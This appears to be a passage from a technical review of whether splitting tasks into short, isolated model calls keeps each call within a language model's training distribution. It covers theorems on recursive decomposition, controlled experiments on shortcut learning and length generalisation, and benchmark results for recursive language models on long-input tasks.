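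The theorem's basic bound also assumes context isolation, meaning that the program sends the model only the prompt for each step. If the model instead works through all the steps in one growing context, each step adds a term to the bound that measures how much the surrounding text lowers the probability of the correct next state. Text that raises this probability adds no penalty. The theorem doesn't determine whether the context in a given chain of thought is harmful or helpful, so that has to be measured.

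Finally, as Tong and colleagues state, their theorem does not show that an arbitrary Transformer must fail when called directly. An explicit plan also does not help by itself. In their arithmetic experiment, the model did worse with a correct plan whose steps it had not practised than with no plan.

### A split into short calls always exists

The theorem of Tong and colleagues assumes that someone has already split the task. Yang, Srebro and Li prove a much more general result about whether splits exist: every computable problem has a recursive split in which each context is exponentially shorter than the whole computation.

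They measure the longest single context separately from the total text in all the paused contexts, since only the active context has to fit into the model's window. If the input has *n* tokens and an ordinary algorithm takes *T* steps, their construction needs contexts of about *n* tokens plus a multiple of log *T*. The logarithm appears because each call has to include the number of the step it is about. In binary, a million takes 20 digits and a billion takes 30. A chain of thought that records every step of a billion-step computation would need a context of around a billion tokens. Cleverer chains of thought may need less, but known limits rule out anything much below the square root of *T* for problems that need *T* steps, so the gap remains exponential.

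The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A head moves along a tape of cells and, following a fixed table of rules, reads and writes one symbol at a time. Three kinds of question are enough to reconstruct the computation:

1. Which state was the machine's control in after *t* steps?
2. Where was the head after *t* steps?
3. Which symbol was in cell *p* after *t* steps?

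A call finds its answer by making similar calls about the step before. To find the symbol in cell *p* after 90 steps, it first makes a call to find where the head was after 89. If the head was somewhere else, the cell has not changed, so it makes another call to get the symbol in cell *p* after 89 steps and returns that. If the head was at cell *p*, it makes calls to get the control state and the symbol under the head, then looks up in the table what the machine wrote. The chain ends at step 0, where the tape contains just the input. No call needs more than the input, a couple of numbers and a few short answers.

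This works for any computable problem because it splits the computation into successive steps in time, so the problem does not need to have natural parts. If premise 3 required only that calls be short, the premise would hold for every computable problem.

### What the short contexts cost

The theorem places no limit on call depth or running time, and its construction uses a lot of both. The call for step 90 pauses until the call for step 89 returns, which in turn pauses until the call for step 88 returns, and so on. The stack of paused calls can therefore become about as deep as the computation is long, so a billion-step computation could require on the order of a billion paused contexts.

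The number of calls is a bigger problem, because each call starts several others and different branches recompute the same answers. The total can grow as fast as 4^*T*, which is about a trillion for a computation of twenty steps. Yang, Srebro and Li point out that storing and reusing each answer avoids the repetition, although their basic recursive model doesn't include such a store.

Even with stored answers, the program can need many calls. Suppose the head moves one cell to the right at each of 1,000 steps. To check that each new cell still contains its original symbol, the program traces that cell back to step 0, which takes about half a million different questions in total. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the program needs fewer than about five errors per million calls to beat a direct call that succeeds 10% of the time. The theorem avoids this problem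 by assuming that calls never make mistakes.

Nobody would split a practical task this way, and a better split may need far fewer calls. But limiting the depth to avoid making so many calls also limits what the theorem can guarantee. Yang, Srebro and Li prove that, given contexts of the same length, recursion to a fixed depth can solve only the problems that a model could solve by repeatedly summarising its own work in a single context, and can solve all of them. The support-log program has a fixed depth, since its sub-calls make no further calls. That is enough to count entries, but the exponential advantage requires calls nested to a depth that grows with the problem.

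### A short context need not be a familiar one

The Transformer in the proof has no training distribution. Yang, Srebro and Li construct its weights to encode the machine's rules and carry out the required lookups exactly, so the proof doesn't show whether a trained model would also answer the questions correctly.

One of these calls might contain a label for "cell", the original input, and the binary numbers 1011010 and 110, which ask for the symbol in cell 6 after 90 steps. This prompt is short, but a language model's training data may contain nothing like it. A prompt with 25,000 tokens of ordinary business correspondence is long but quite familiar. In the density-ratio bound, *c* could be infinite for the short prompt and modest for the long one. The theorem limits only the length of an input, while *P*(*x*) also depends on the input's format, vocabulary and subject, and on the operation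 it asks for. In their experiments, Yang, Srebro and Li made the format familiar by training the models on records of the same kinds of call that the models would later have to make.

The later paper by Yang and colleagues states a condition that does concern training. If a model is right on all its training data, and its output depends only on the context visible to the current call, then it is also right on any new task whose visible contexts all occurred in training, however deep or long the task is. This is the argument for splitting with premise 1 replaced by exact repetition. It works for single-digit arithmetic, where a small set of subproblems recurs. Calls in ordinary language rarely repeat an earlier text exactly, so a guarantee for them needs weaker conditions, such as a bound on the density ratio and a low average error.

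The guarantee also no longer holds once the model meets a new subproblem, even a very short one. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the model with isolated contexts lost much of its accuracy only on the longest computations, where some individual contexts were longer than any in training.

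## What do experiments with known training data show?

Researchers who generate all of a small model's training data can change one thing at a time, such as the length of the problems or the amount of text allowed in each call, and check whether splitting the task helps for the proposed reason.

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues trained small Transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), built from a fixed library of 21 functions. Each result is a single digit or a truth value. Some functions, such as double, take one step. Others call other functions, and three can call themselves repeatedly, so a short expression can take thousands of tokens to evaluate.

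### One calculation in two formats

With context isolation, the model evaluates add(square(double(2)), 1) as follows:

1. The root context contains the whole expression. The model writes a call for the first argument, square(double(2)), and the system pauses this context.
2. A new context contains only square(double(2)). The model writes a call for double(2), and the system pauses this context too.
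3. A third context contains only double(2). The model returns 4.
4. The second context resumes with the 4 added. The model squares it, keeps the last digit of 16 and returns 6.
5. The root context resumes with the 6 added. The model reads the second argument, 1, and returns 7.

The other format, a chain of thought, puts the same steps in one trace, so when the model reaches the final 7, it can still read the 4 and the calls that produced it. With isolation, the root context at that point contains the original expression, the 6 and the 1, but not the 4.

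Yang and colleagues trained one network on isolated contexts and another on whole traces. Both had six layers and about 11 million parameters, and both learned from the same expressions. The correct next token was also the same in both formats, so the networks differed mainly in the input available when predicting it.

### A rule that works only in training

The extra text matters if it contains a cue that happens to match the answer. One experiment uses expressions of the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a longer calculation. In the training data, the researchers always chose Y so that the final answer equals the value of Z. For example, if Z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which becomes 1, so they set Y to 2 to make the answer 3.

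A network that reads the whole trace can skip the addition and copy the 3 from earlier in the text. This gives the right answer throughout training. If a test problem has Y = 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. With isolation, the root context contains only the 1 and the 2. The network can't recover the earlier 3 from the 1, since 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice.

To explain why a network might learn to copy, Yang and colleagues assume a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data, where length is the number of bits needed to write the rule down. If the chosen rule has *b* bits and the learner saw *n* independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on fresh examples from the same distribution is at most

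(*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*.

For a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.7%. It depends on the length of the rule that the learner picks and very little on the number of possible rules, because having a million times as many rules to choose from adds only about 20 bits to the rule's length.

A network that reads the whole trace can also learn the correct rule by finding the part that belongs to the current subproblem and ignoring the rest. Yang and colleagues prove that this takes a fixed number of extra layers and multiplies the number of parameters by at most a constant. If these additions made the rule three times as long, the bound in the example would rise to 2.1%, and three times as much data would bring it back down. The extra text is therefore nearly harmless in distribution. The bound holds even if the learner picks the copying rule, because copying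 gives the right answer on problems like those in training.

The bound does not cover other problems. On those problems, the preference for short rules can do harm, because the shortest rule that fits the training data may be the wrong one.

The experiments fit the in-distribution part of this theory. Yang and colleagues varied the training set from 100 expressions to several hundred thousand and tested the networks on new expressions of the same kind. The isolated network needed fewer examples to become accurate, but with enough data both networks were almost perfect.

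### What Proposition 7 and Theorem 8 guarantee

By Proposition 7, an isolated model that makes no errors on its training contexts stays right when those exact contexts recur, because the same input has to give the same output. A network that reads the whole trace gets the same guarantee if it has learned to ignore everything outside the current context, which an isolated model never sees.

The proposition assumes that the visible context determines the correct output. This is true of double(2), but not of a support-log entry that reads "same problem as yesterday" if the previous day's entry went to a different sub-call.

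In Theorem 8, suppose the network that reads the whole trace has learned a rule that fits all the training data and is strictly shorter than any such rule that reads only the isolated context. Then for at least one training trace, the network answers correctly when it reads the full trace but incorrectly when it reads only the isolated context. Otherwise, its rule would also fit all the training data when reading only isolated contexts, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

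Theorem 8 guarantees at least one failure but doesn't establish how common such failures are. The failure also occurs when the network receives a subproblem by itself, so the theorem doesn't directly predict what happens on longer problems.

The theorem also doesn't show that a shorter wrong rule exists for any particular training set. Yang and colleagues note that there can't be one if every isolated context also appears in the training set as a complete text. This could matter for general-purpose models, which have probably seen many small sums and short questions on their own as well as inside longer documents. But such a model could still go wrong, because a learner may pick a context-dependent rule even when that rule isn't shorter.

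### Longer and deeper calculations

For the main length test, Yang and colleagues trained both networks on expressions whose traces had at most 595 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Trace length in tokens | Isolated contexts | Whole trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 298–595 (as in training) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 595–744 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
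| 744–893 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 893–1,190 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,190–1,488 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 1,488–1,785 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 1,785–2,975 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 2,975 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The whole-trace network was about as accurate as random guessing among ten digits on traces more than twice as long as those in training. The isolated network still got more than 95% right on traces almost three times the training length.

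Shortcuts could explain this collapse, but so could the way the networks represent position. Both use learned absolute positions, meaning they learn a separate set of numbers to mark each position in the context. The whole-trace network was trained on traces of up to 595 tokens, so it had no practice with positions far beyond that and would probably struggle on longer traces even if it had learned the correct rule. This explanation still supports splitting, because isolation keeps the network within familiar positions. But it makes the length test weaker evidence that extra text leads networks to learn wrong rules.

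The isolated network has a similar problem on the longest traces. Its training contexts had at most 115 tokens, but some of the longest test problems required longer ones. When Yang and colleagues left out those problems, accuracy on traces over 2,975 tokens rose from 76.4% to 85.0%, so overlong contexts explain only part of the drop.

Small errors also add up over more calls, but this doesn't seem to explain the rest. The network failed on about 0.4% of traces between 298 and 595 tokens. If failures rose in proportion to length, the rate on the longest traces would be around 4%, but it was 15%. Perhaps long calculations also produce contexts that are unfamiliar in other ways.

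These figures are imprecise because few test problems were this long. The smallest length group had 72 expressions, and this was probably that group, since 76.4% and 9.7% correspond to 55 and 7 out of 72. If so, the true accuracy behind the 76.4% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 85%.

In the depth test, Yang and colleagues trained both networks on expressions with at most ten levels of calls and tested them on expressions including some with 22 or more. No test problem required a context longer than the 160-token maximum in training, which avoids the problem of overlong contexts. The isolated network remained accurate, while the whole-trace network's accuracy fell steadily with depth. Deeper calculations tend to have longer traces, though, so unfamiliar positions may also have contributed to this decline.

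### Splits whose calls are still too long

Splitting a task can help even when most of the calls are longer than anything in training. In *Re-Tuning*, Pasewark, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned general-purpose LLaMA models to add numbers of up to 15 digits. To add 1234 and 4567, the model calls itself on 234 + 567, then on 34 + 67, and finally on 4 + 7. Each call has its own context, which contains all the digits still to be added. Adding two 60-digit numbers therefore requires 45 calls on numbers longer than any in the fine-tuning data.

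The models still got nearly half of the 60-digit sums right. Models that Pasewark and colleagues trained to answer directly got none right beyond 20 digits, and those trained to write out their steps in one context got none right beyond 15. So a program can do much better than a single call without being fully locally in distribution.

The unfamiliar length did harm when the model wrote out the next subproblem, which requires copying a long string of digits. In a sample of sums with more than 30 digits, the model often made a mistake at this step and almost never recovered from it.

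The mix of training problems also mattered. Most numbers with up to 15 digits are long, so random sampling produces very few short sums, but the program ends every calculation with them. In terms of the density ratio, short sums were much more common in the program than in training. When Pasewark and colleagues replaced some of the long training sums with an equal number of short ones, accuracy on 50-digit sums rose from zero to 69%.

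*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) uses one model to find a part of an expression that is ready to be solved and another to replace that part with its value. Repeating these two steps reduced the loss of accuracy on expressions nested more deeply than those in training.

### Six planted shortcuts

The best evidence that extra text can teach a network the wrong rule comes from experiments in which Yang and colleagues planted a misleading cue in the training data. In each of six constructions, a cue in the whole trace matched the answer to every training problem, but isolation kept it out of the context in which the network gave its answer. The test problems had the same form, but the cue no longer matched the answer. They did not have to be longer than the training problems, so unfamiliar positions are a much less likely explanation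 for errors.

The table shows each network's accuracy on 300 test problems. The last column shows how often the whole-trace network gave the answer that the cue suggested.

| Cue that matched the answer in training | Isolated contexts | Whole trace | Whole-trace network followed the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A value returned deep in the calculation | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A number inside a hidden helper calculation | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
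| The sum of the first three intermediate results | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| The sum of the last three intermediate results | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| The sum of the positions where the intermediate result was zero | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the answer came at an even or odd position in the trace | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

The first row is the copying example. On problems that followed the training pattern, the whole-trace network scored at least 99.7% in all six cases, so an ordinary test would not have revealed that it had learned the wrong rule. In the second case, the isolated network scored only 90.3% on such problems, so hiding the cue reduced accuracy while the cue was reliable.

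These experiments show that the whole-trace network follows misleading cues, but they don't show that it does so because the cues are simpler. In the third case, following the cue requires adding three numbers from different places in the trace, while the correct last step is to add two numbers, so the cue looks like more work to a person. The tests record the networks' answers, not the length of the rules they learned, so it isn't clear whether the condition of Theorem 8 holds here.

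Yang and colleagues also chose cues that matched every training answer and that isolation would hide. Ordinary data may contain cues that are less reliable or that appear inside the isolated context. They excluded variants in which the isolated context revealed the hidden value, because the isolated network could then learn the same shortcut. They also excluded variants in which the root context lacked enough information to determine the correct answer, because isolation could then cause errors even without a visible cue. Isolation therefore protects against misleading text only when the split puts that text in a different context from the one used to produce the answer.

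The isolated network's errors in the copying example may have a similar cause. In training, the single digit Z determines Y, so the final addition involves at most ten different pairs of numbers. The test includes other pairs. Training also includes addition elsewhere in the calculations, but the network may have learned something narrower than general addition for this last step.

### Training for the split

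Each network in these experiments was trained on the format in which it was tested. The isolated network was never given a whole trace, and its training covered all the calls it would have to make, including when to start a new one. A general-purpose model, by contrast, is trained mostly on continuous text, and when it is used in an agent, an outside program decides what it can read in each call.

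Yang, Li and colleagues, in *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, suggest that reliable agents may need limits on what a model can see. But applying such limits only after training could also do harm. The failure in Theorem 8 happens when a model trained on whole traces receives a subproblem by itself, as it would when a program isolates a context. Measuring how serious this is would require training a network on whole traces and then running it with isolated contexts, a combination that Yang and colleagues don't include in their comparison.

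The test also doesn't show whether a model can find a good split. The structure of each expression determines the split, and the training traces show the network exactly how to carry it out, so premises 3 and 4 hold by design.

Yang, Srebro and Li tested a setup somewhat closer to an agent. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained model with three billion parameters, to solve logic puzzles in which it must decide whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. The model picks something still undecided, such as whether Alice joins a project, and calls itself to check whether the puzzle has a solution if she does. If not, it tries assuming that she doesn't.

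The model was right on 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones, where guessing would score 50%. On hard puzzles, which were not in the fine-tuning data, it scored 64%. Much larger models scored between 46% and 53% on the hard puzzles, but they were only prompted and had no comparable training. There was no comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same puzzles in a single context, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from splitting.

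The weak result on hard puzzles may be due to each call receiving the entire original puzzle as well as its own assignment. Hard puzzles have 31 to 50 conditions, while easy and medium ones have at most 30. So every call on a hard puzzle contains more conditions than any call in the fine-tuning data, even if its own part of the search is simple.

### Searching through games of Go

Yang, Srebro and Li ran a cleaner comparison on four-by-four Go, using models with about three million parameters that they trained from scratch. Given a position, the model must determine whether the player to move can force a win. It proves a win by finding one move that leaves the opponent in a losing position, and a loss by showing that every legal move leaves the opponent in a winning one. With isolation, each call receives one board position and returns only "win" or "lose".

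They compared this with a chain of thought and with PENCIL, which keeps a single context but replaces finished work with its result. All three models learned from the same proofs. For the length test, they trained on the 80,000 positions with the shortest proofs and tested on positions with the longest. The proofs, when written as one trace, averaged 677 tokens in training and 6,956 in the test.

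| Method | Whole proof correct, familiar lengths | Whole proof correct, longer proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Isolated contexts | 91.8% | 38.5% |

A proof counts as correct only if every token the model has to predict is right. The longer proofs required an average of 316 contexts. If errors were independent and equally likely in each context, 38.5% accuracy on whole proofs would correspond to about 99.7% accuracy per context.

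The models here encode position with RoPE, which represents the distance between tokens and doesn't need a learned marker for each position. Untrained position markers therefore can't explain the result, although the longer traces contain distances that were absent from the chain-of-thought model's training. Isolation keeps these distances short. In the test on familiar lengths, the longest context had 54 tokens with isolation, 595 with PENCIL and 16,356 with a chain of thought.

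At each step of the length test, the researchers gave the model the correct preceding text, even if it had just made a mistake. The scores therefore measure whether the model gets each next step right, not how often it would finish a long search on its own.

The researchers also let the models run freely on problems of familiar lengths. All three gave the correct final answer at least 96.5% of the time. When the moves and intermediate results also had to form a valid proof, the isolated model scored 96.9%, PENCIL 90.6% and the chain of thought 81.6%. So on familiar problems, isolation made little difference to the final answer, as the theory of Yang and colleagues would suggest, but a larger difference to whether the reasoning supported it.

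### When the steps themselves are unfamiliar

More training on the same kind of problem does not necessarily help with new ones. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer compound tasks directly. The models were almost perfect on familiar problems but failed badly when the distribution changed, even after more than ten million training examples.

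Intermediate steps can help if training covers the relations between them. Prystawski, Li and Goodman showed this in *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023) by training a language model on sets of related variables, with some variables left out of each example. The model might see A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. To estimate how A affects C, it could answer directly or first write down a value for B. This step helped only when the training examples contained small groups of variables that strongly influenced each other. The result is an early version of the argument for splitting tasks, with familiar pairs of variables in place of familiar model calls.

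Writing out a chain of thought does not bring an unfamiliar step within a model's training distribution. In the letter-string tests by Zhao and colleagues, models still wrote out their steps, but performance broke down as the combination of operations, text length or prompt format moved away from the training data.

Tong and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar steps for the same task, adding seven-digit numbers. They started with Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model that could already add numbers of up to five digits reliably, and trained it on 20,000 six-digit sums. They then gave it one of two plans. For 1,234,561 + 1,323,212, the first plan works as follows:

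1. Set aside the last digits, 1 and 2.
2. Add the remaining six-digit numbers: 123,456 + 132,321 = 255,777.
3. Multiply by 10 to get 2,557,770.
4. Add the last digits: 1 + 2 = 3.
5. Combine the results to get 2,557,773.

The second plan instead sets aside the leading million from each number. The model adds 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 and 234,561 + 323,212, then combines the results. Both plans are correct, but the model had 10,000 training examples for each operation in the first plan and no additional training on the seven-digit additions in the second, which it could not do reliably even on their own. The second plan may still look easier to a person.

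The first plan made the model much more accurate than answering directly, and the second made it less accurate. With the first plan, nearly all the early steps were correct, and most errors came when the model combined the results. With the second, accuracy fell from one step to the next. The second plan did badly overall even though it also included a six-digit sum, a kind of problem the model had practised.

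The second plan might have worked just as well with 10,000 examples of each of its operations, so the comparison does not show that setting aside the last digit is better in general. Both plans also ran in one growing text, so the difference between them comes from the steps, not from context isolation.

Tong and colleagues removed most of these complications in a smaller experiment with models trained from scratch. All calculations were modulo 17, so there were only 17 possible answers. The models practised three operations: adding 1, doubling and subtracting 3. The test task was to compute 2*x* − 1, which these operations give when applied in that order. For comparison, a second three-step plan reached the same result by adding 2, then doubling and subtracting 2 in a single step, then subtracting 3. The models had never practised its first two steps.

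With 64 worked examples in the prompt, the error rates were:

- 0.8% with the practised plan.
- 89.8% with the unpractised plan.
- 96.5% with a direct answer.

More examples helped only with the practised plan, whose error rate was 45.6% with one example. The direct answers were slightly worse than random guessing, which would be wrong 94.1% of the time. We would expect this if the models treated the new task as one of the three they knew, since doubling never gives the same result as 2*x* − 1, and each of the other two operations matches it for only one of the 17 inputs.

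Errors in individual steps also accounted for almost all of the practised plan's final error. With four examples, the three steps' error rates added up to 7.4%, and the whole plan's measured error rate was 7.2%.

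## Do large models do better when long inputs are split?

Researchers cannot control which inputs are familiar to a large commercial model, so most experiments on such models vary input length instead. They compare a single call that reads a very long text with a program that handles the text in pieces. The pieces are presumably more familiar than the whole, although none of these experiments checks this. The most tested program is the recursive language model.

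### How a recursive language model runs

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built their system around a Python programming environment. With the support log as input, a run could go like this:

1. The system stores the whole log as a variable called `context`. It also provides a function, `llm_query`, that sends a text to a model and returns the answer.
2. The root call receives instructions, the length of the log and a short sample of it. It writes some Python code, perhaps to print a few entries and see how they are laid out.
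3. The system runs the code. The next root call receives that code and a shortened copy of whatever it printed, and writes more code. This time, the code might cut the log into forty slices and use `llm_query` on each slice in a loop.
4. The sub-calls run with context isolation. Their answers come back as ordinary values in the program, here a list of forty numbers, and the code adds them up.
5. When the code assigns a value to a variable reserved for the final answer, the system stops and returns that value.

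A run usually has several root calls, which share one growing history. The system shortens all printed text, so the log doesn't fill up the history. The final answer is a variable, which lets the code assemble an answer longer than the model could write in one call.

The root model decides how large the slices are. GPT-5's instructions say that a sub-call can take around 500,000 characters, roughly 125,000 tokens of English, and encourage it to put a lot of text into each one. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, tended to put little text into each one. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, it sent each line of an input with more than a thousand lines to a separate sub-call, even though its instructions warned against making too many. Two RLMs can therefore give their sub-calls very different inputs on the same task, and a benchmark score doesn't show how familiar those inputs were.

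### The original tests

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls, and Qwen3-Coder. They used four main benchmarks:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of program files.
- BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require facts from several documents in a set of 1,000.
- OOLONG requires the model to sort a long list of short questions into types, then count or compare the types. It is the closest of the four to the support log, because almost every line affects the answer.
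- OOLONG-Pairs uses the same data but asks for lists that depend on pairs of entries.

The table gives the scores from the paper's May 2026 revision. Without sub-calls, the model could still store the input as a variable and search it with code.

| Benchmark and input length in tokens | Model | Direct call | RLM without sub-calls | RLM with sub-calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQA, 23,000–4.2 million | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
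| | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

The largest gains arise because the inputs exceed GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens. All BrowseComp-Plus inputs are too long for a direct call. Some CodeQA inputs are too, which helps explain why direct calls did no better there than guessing among four options. An RLM is clearly useful for such inputs, but these gains are not evidence that familiar inputs make a model more reliable, because the direct calls could not process the inputs.

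The two OOLONG benchmarks are more informative because their inputs fit in the context window. On OOLONG, GPT-5 improved from 44.0 to 56.0 even though a weaker model handled the sub-calls. Without sub-calls, it did worse than a direct call. Zhang and colleagues observed that models without sub-calls had to sort the entries by keyword, a method that would also miss many of the failed payments in the support log. These results are the best evidence in the original tests that splitting itself helps.

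For both models, about three quarters of the gain on OOLONG-Pairs came without any sub-calls. In a direct call, the model has to keep track of a huge number of pairs and write out a long answer, while a few lines of code can go through them all and build the list.

Sub-calls helped much less when the root model also had to read the whole input. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same kind of coding environment as the RLM and let it make sub-calls, but left the input in its context. It scored 40.0 on OOLONG and 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs, while the RLM scored 56.0 and 58.0.

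Coding agents benefited from the same change. Claude Code's score rose from 12.0 to 62.0 on CodeQA and from 40.2 to 48.0 on OOLONG when Zhang and colleagues moved the input from its prompt into a file. OpenCode, another coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus using GPT-5 with the input in a file, higher than any RLM in the paper.

### What happens without sub-calls

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) repeated three of these tests at Apple with the same two models. When they switched off the sub-calls, GPT-5's score rose from 86.0 to 89.7 on BrowseComp-Plus and from 59.5 to 65.2 on CodeQA, but fell from 53.0 to 50.5 on OOLONG. Qwen3-Coder did worse without sub-calls on all three.

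The next table shows how many points sub-calls added to or took away from an RLM's score in each paper.

| Benchmark | Model | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | +4.5 | +6.6 |

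On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the two papers report effects in opposite directions for both models. Chance could easily explain this. CodeQA has 50 questions in these tests, so a four-point difference is only two questions. The Apple scores on CodeQA are probably steadier, because a score such as 59.5 isn't possible in a single run of 50 questions and must be an average over several runs. But even a steady average over these 50 questions might not hold for other questions.

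On OOLONG, sub-calls helped both models in both papers. The size of GPT-5's gain is unclear, mainly because the version without sub-calls scored 36.0 in the original paper and 50.5 in Apple's.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested a system that runs the model eight times on the same task and keeps the runs that gave the most common answer. It then picks one of these based on both the length of the reasoning and the confidence that the model reported at each step. Even without sub-calls, this raised GPT-5 to 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 74.1 on CodeQA, well above a single RLM run with sub-calls. The eight runs happen in parallel, so the user doesn't wait much longer, but they use a lot more computation. On OOLONG, the system still did better with sub-calls (65.5) than without (60.7).

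They conclude that sub-calls are not the main reason RLMs work. This seems right for CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, which mostly require finding a few relevant passages. Code can do much of that by searching. But OOLONG requires judging the meaning of nearly every line, so a program needs a model to read them.

These results show that part of an RLM's gain comes from keeping text out of the context and handling it with code. Familiarity may still matter. Even without sub-calls, an RLM gives the root model only short excerpts, so each call may be more familiar than one that reads millions of tokens. But code also searches and counts exactly, however unusual the text is, and gains from this don't depend on the training distribution.

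### When the input is short enough to read directly

Splitting can make results worse when a direct call can already handle the input well. Zhang and colleagues tested inputs from about 8,000 to a million tokens and found that the RLM consistently beat GPT-5 above roughly 16,000. In the first version of their paper, they noted that GPT-5 did slightly better by itself on shorter inputs.

Alizadeh and colleagues got much less favourable results. They used about 650 OOLONG tasks of different lengths and all of LongBench-v2, which has about 500 questions and includes CodeQA. Below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than a direct call. Sub-calls helped most with questions about code and structured data, and less with questions about documents and past conversations. So the length at which splitting starts to help seems to depend on the task as well as the model, which fits the break-even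 calculation.

### Letting sub-calls split again

In the tests above, sub-calls could not start further calls, a setup usually called depth 1. With deeper recursion, a sub-call gets its own coding environment, where it can divide its piece further.

Raising the recursion depth from 1 to 3 increased GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 76.0, although that benchmark has only 20 questions. On OOLONG, GPT-5 gained only two points. For Qwen3-Coder, the same change lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 32.0 and the CodeQA score from 56.0 to 44.0, but raised the BrowseComp-Plus score from 44.7 to 68.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to faulty code. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and with deeper recursion the sub-calls have to write code too. Premise 4 then has to hold for every call that can split its piece, not just the root.

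*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small reproduction, found that deeper recursion was harmful. It tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on OOLONG inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens and on a simple search for a number hidden in a long text.

| Test | Model | Direct call | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden number | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
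| | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Each score comes from one run on 20 questions. The drop from 42.1 to 33.7 amounts to less than two questions, so it is weak evidence about depth. DeepSeek's zero is also misleading because, as Wang explains in an appendix, the model found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Its improvement to 42.1 may therefore have little to do with better counting.

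Kimi K2's loss at depth 1 is larger, equal to about five of the 20 questions. This fits the finding that an RLM can hurt a model that already handles the input well. Some failures came from the software around the model. For instance, Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python that would print the answer, and the scoring counted this as wrong.

A sub-task can be familiar and still lead to a wrong answer. DeepSeek had to find the "magic numbers" in a text, but at depth 2 it replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which describe especially stable atomic nuclei. The reply correctly answers a question that was probably in the model's training data, but the task was to report the numbers in the text.

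Deeper recursion also took much longer. On the hidden-number test, DeepSeek averaged 3.6 seconds for a direct call, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Part of this delay comes from running sub-calls one after another, which a better implementation could avoid.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may need less help with long inputs. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, and several other models. It uses four tasks that a program cannot solve just by processing each part of the input separately. In the first, the model has to find the five people out of 160 who meet several conditions, using evidence scattered over about 120,000 tokens of documents.

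The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy and the average cost per problem. An answer counts as correct only if it is completely right.

| Task | Direct call | RLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the people who meet every condition | 58% ($0.69) | 44% ($0.66) |
| Find 15 memos that contradict the other memos | 44% ($1.17) | 92% ($7.23) |
| Trace an eight-step calculation through shuffled records | 94% ($0.65) | 76% ($1.47) |
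| Find pairs of programs that do the same thing | 44% ($0.78) | 2% ($7.86) |

The RLM did much better than the direct call on the memos and worse on the other three tasks. Its average accuracy was 53.5%, against 60.0% for the direct call, and it cost about five times as much. On the program pairs, it cost ten times as much and almost never found the full answer. The two programs in a pair can be far apart in the input, so the slice given to a sub-call may not contain both.

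Even the gain on the memos does not seem to require sub-calls. GPT-5.6 Sol got every memo problem right with mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent that gives the model a command line and files. Each problem cost $0.58, about a twelfth of the RLM's cost. An efficient solution, well suited to code, is to read the memos once, turn their statements into a table of facts and check the table for conflicts.

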